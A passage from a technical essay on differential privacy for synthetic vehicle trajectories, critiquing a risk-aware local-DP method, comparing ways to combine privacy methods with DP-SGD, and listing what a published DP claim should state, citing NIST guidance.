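Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-aware Road-network Trajectory Synthesis under Local Differential Privacy*, also avoid a list of places. Under *local differential privacy*, each phone randomises its data before uploading, so that users need not trust the collector. In their method, a phone divides each trip into pieces of at most 30 road segments. It reports the starting segment and the length of each piece with noise, and at each junction it reports which of the $m$ exits the user took. The phone names the true exit with probability

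$$p=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+m-1}$$

and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With three exits, the report is true 58% of the time at an epsilon of 1 and 38% at 0.2, compared with 33% for a guess.

The phone uses a smaller epsilon near the ends of a trip, near long stops and on roads with few exits. The server corrects for the noise to estimate how often drivers take each exit, then generates synthetic trips from those frequencies. On three datasets, the share of high-risk reports that contained the true exit was 22% to 24% lower than with uniform noise, while the share for all reports hardly changed. The synthetic trips also reproduced traffic density with at least 41.6% less error than the best competing method.

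The privacy result is hard to reconcile with the stated budget. In the Porto data, nearly every piece has the maximum of 30 segments, so 29 junction reports share a total epsilon of at most 1.5, or about 0.05 each. At that level, a phone is at most 1.3 percentage points more likely to report the true exit than if it guessed at random. Yet the share of true high-risk reports reportedly fell by 13 points, from 55% to 42%. Either the phones in the experiment used much larger epsilons than the budget allows, or the figures measure something else.

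The guarantee also has a large gap by design, because each report includes, without noise, the road segment the driver was on before the junction. The noise hides Alice's turn into the mosque's street but not the roads that led there. The reports carry no names, but anyone who can link the reports from one trip can reconstruct nearly the whole route. The server also corrects for the noise to recover general driving patterns, so a turn that hundreds of worshippers take can remain visible in the synthetic trips.

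### Combining these methods with DP-SGD

A data holder could combine most of these methods with DP-SGD, but few of the combinations would prove much about religion or politics.

| Method | How to combine it with DP-SGD | What the combination would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Pufferfish, for a secret about one person | Lower the user-level epsilon according to the conversion formula | The model barely changes the odds on that secret, if the assumed correlations are right |
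| Attribute privacy | Lower epsilon until it covers everyone whose record the secret affects | The group's share stays hidden, but the model learns very little |
| PriSTE | Train on reports that the phones have already protected | The listed events stay protected even from the data holder |
| Deletion or merging from a public list | Change every trip before training | The usual DP guarantee, and no influence from the removed details |
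| *diffGHOST* | Use DP-SGD for both networks, and pay separately for the boxes and the memorisation test | The usual DP guarantee, with no additional proof about attributes |
| Risk-aware local DP | Train on the noisy reports | The phones' own guarantee, plus DP for the rest of each user's reports |

Bai and colleagues prove their conversion only for pure DP, whereas DP-SGD also has a delta. The same argument works with a delta if it grows according to the group formula used earlier for repeated trips. For Alice and her nine relatives, the formula raises delta about 15-fold at a DP epsilon of 0.08, which is manageable. The small epsilon is the obstacle, because the generators in the 2025 trajectory study already lost Porto's street plan at an epsilon of 10. The 0.08 also refers to replacing a record, so it corresponds to only about 0.04 under the add-or-remove definition.

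If the secret is whether the proportion is 5% or 10%, the two cases differ in the records of 500 people, so a total epsilon of 1 allows only 0.002 per person. A trajectory generator is unlikely to learn anything useful with the amount of noise this requires.

Merging places or times before training is the most practical option. An agency that removes the day of the week from every trip and then trains with user-level DP-SGD can prove that its generator learned no difference between Fridays and other weekdays. Anyone can check the proof from the training procedure, and it requires no assumptions about how religion and movement are related. The method protects only against inferences that need the weekday, and the agency can no longer use the weekday for anything else.

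### What a published claim should contain

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Special Publication 800-226, 2025) is meant to help organisations assess DP claims. It arranges the relevant considerations in a pyramid, with epsilon and the unit of privacy at the top. Lower layers include the correctness of the algorithm and its implementation, the security of the stored data, and how the organisation collected the data. A failure in a lower layer can undermine everything above it. For example, a small epsilon does not protect the raw trips if an attacker can copy them from an unsecured server.

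For a trajectory generator, "differentially private with an epsilon of 2" is therefore an incomplete claim. The agency should also state delta, the unit of privacy, the definition of neighbouring datasets, which network received the noise, how batches were drawn, and whether any step used real trips outside the privacy budget. If the agency has also merged or removed sensitive places, it should describe that as a separate measure and name the secrets the measure was meant to protect. Otherwise, riders could take the epsilon as a promise that nobody will infer their religion.
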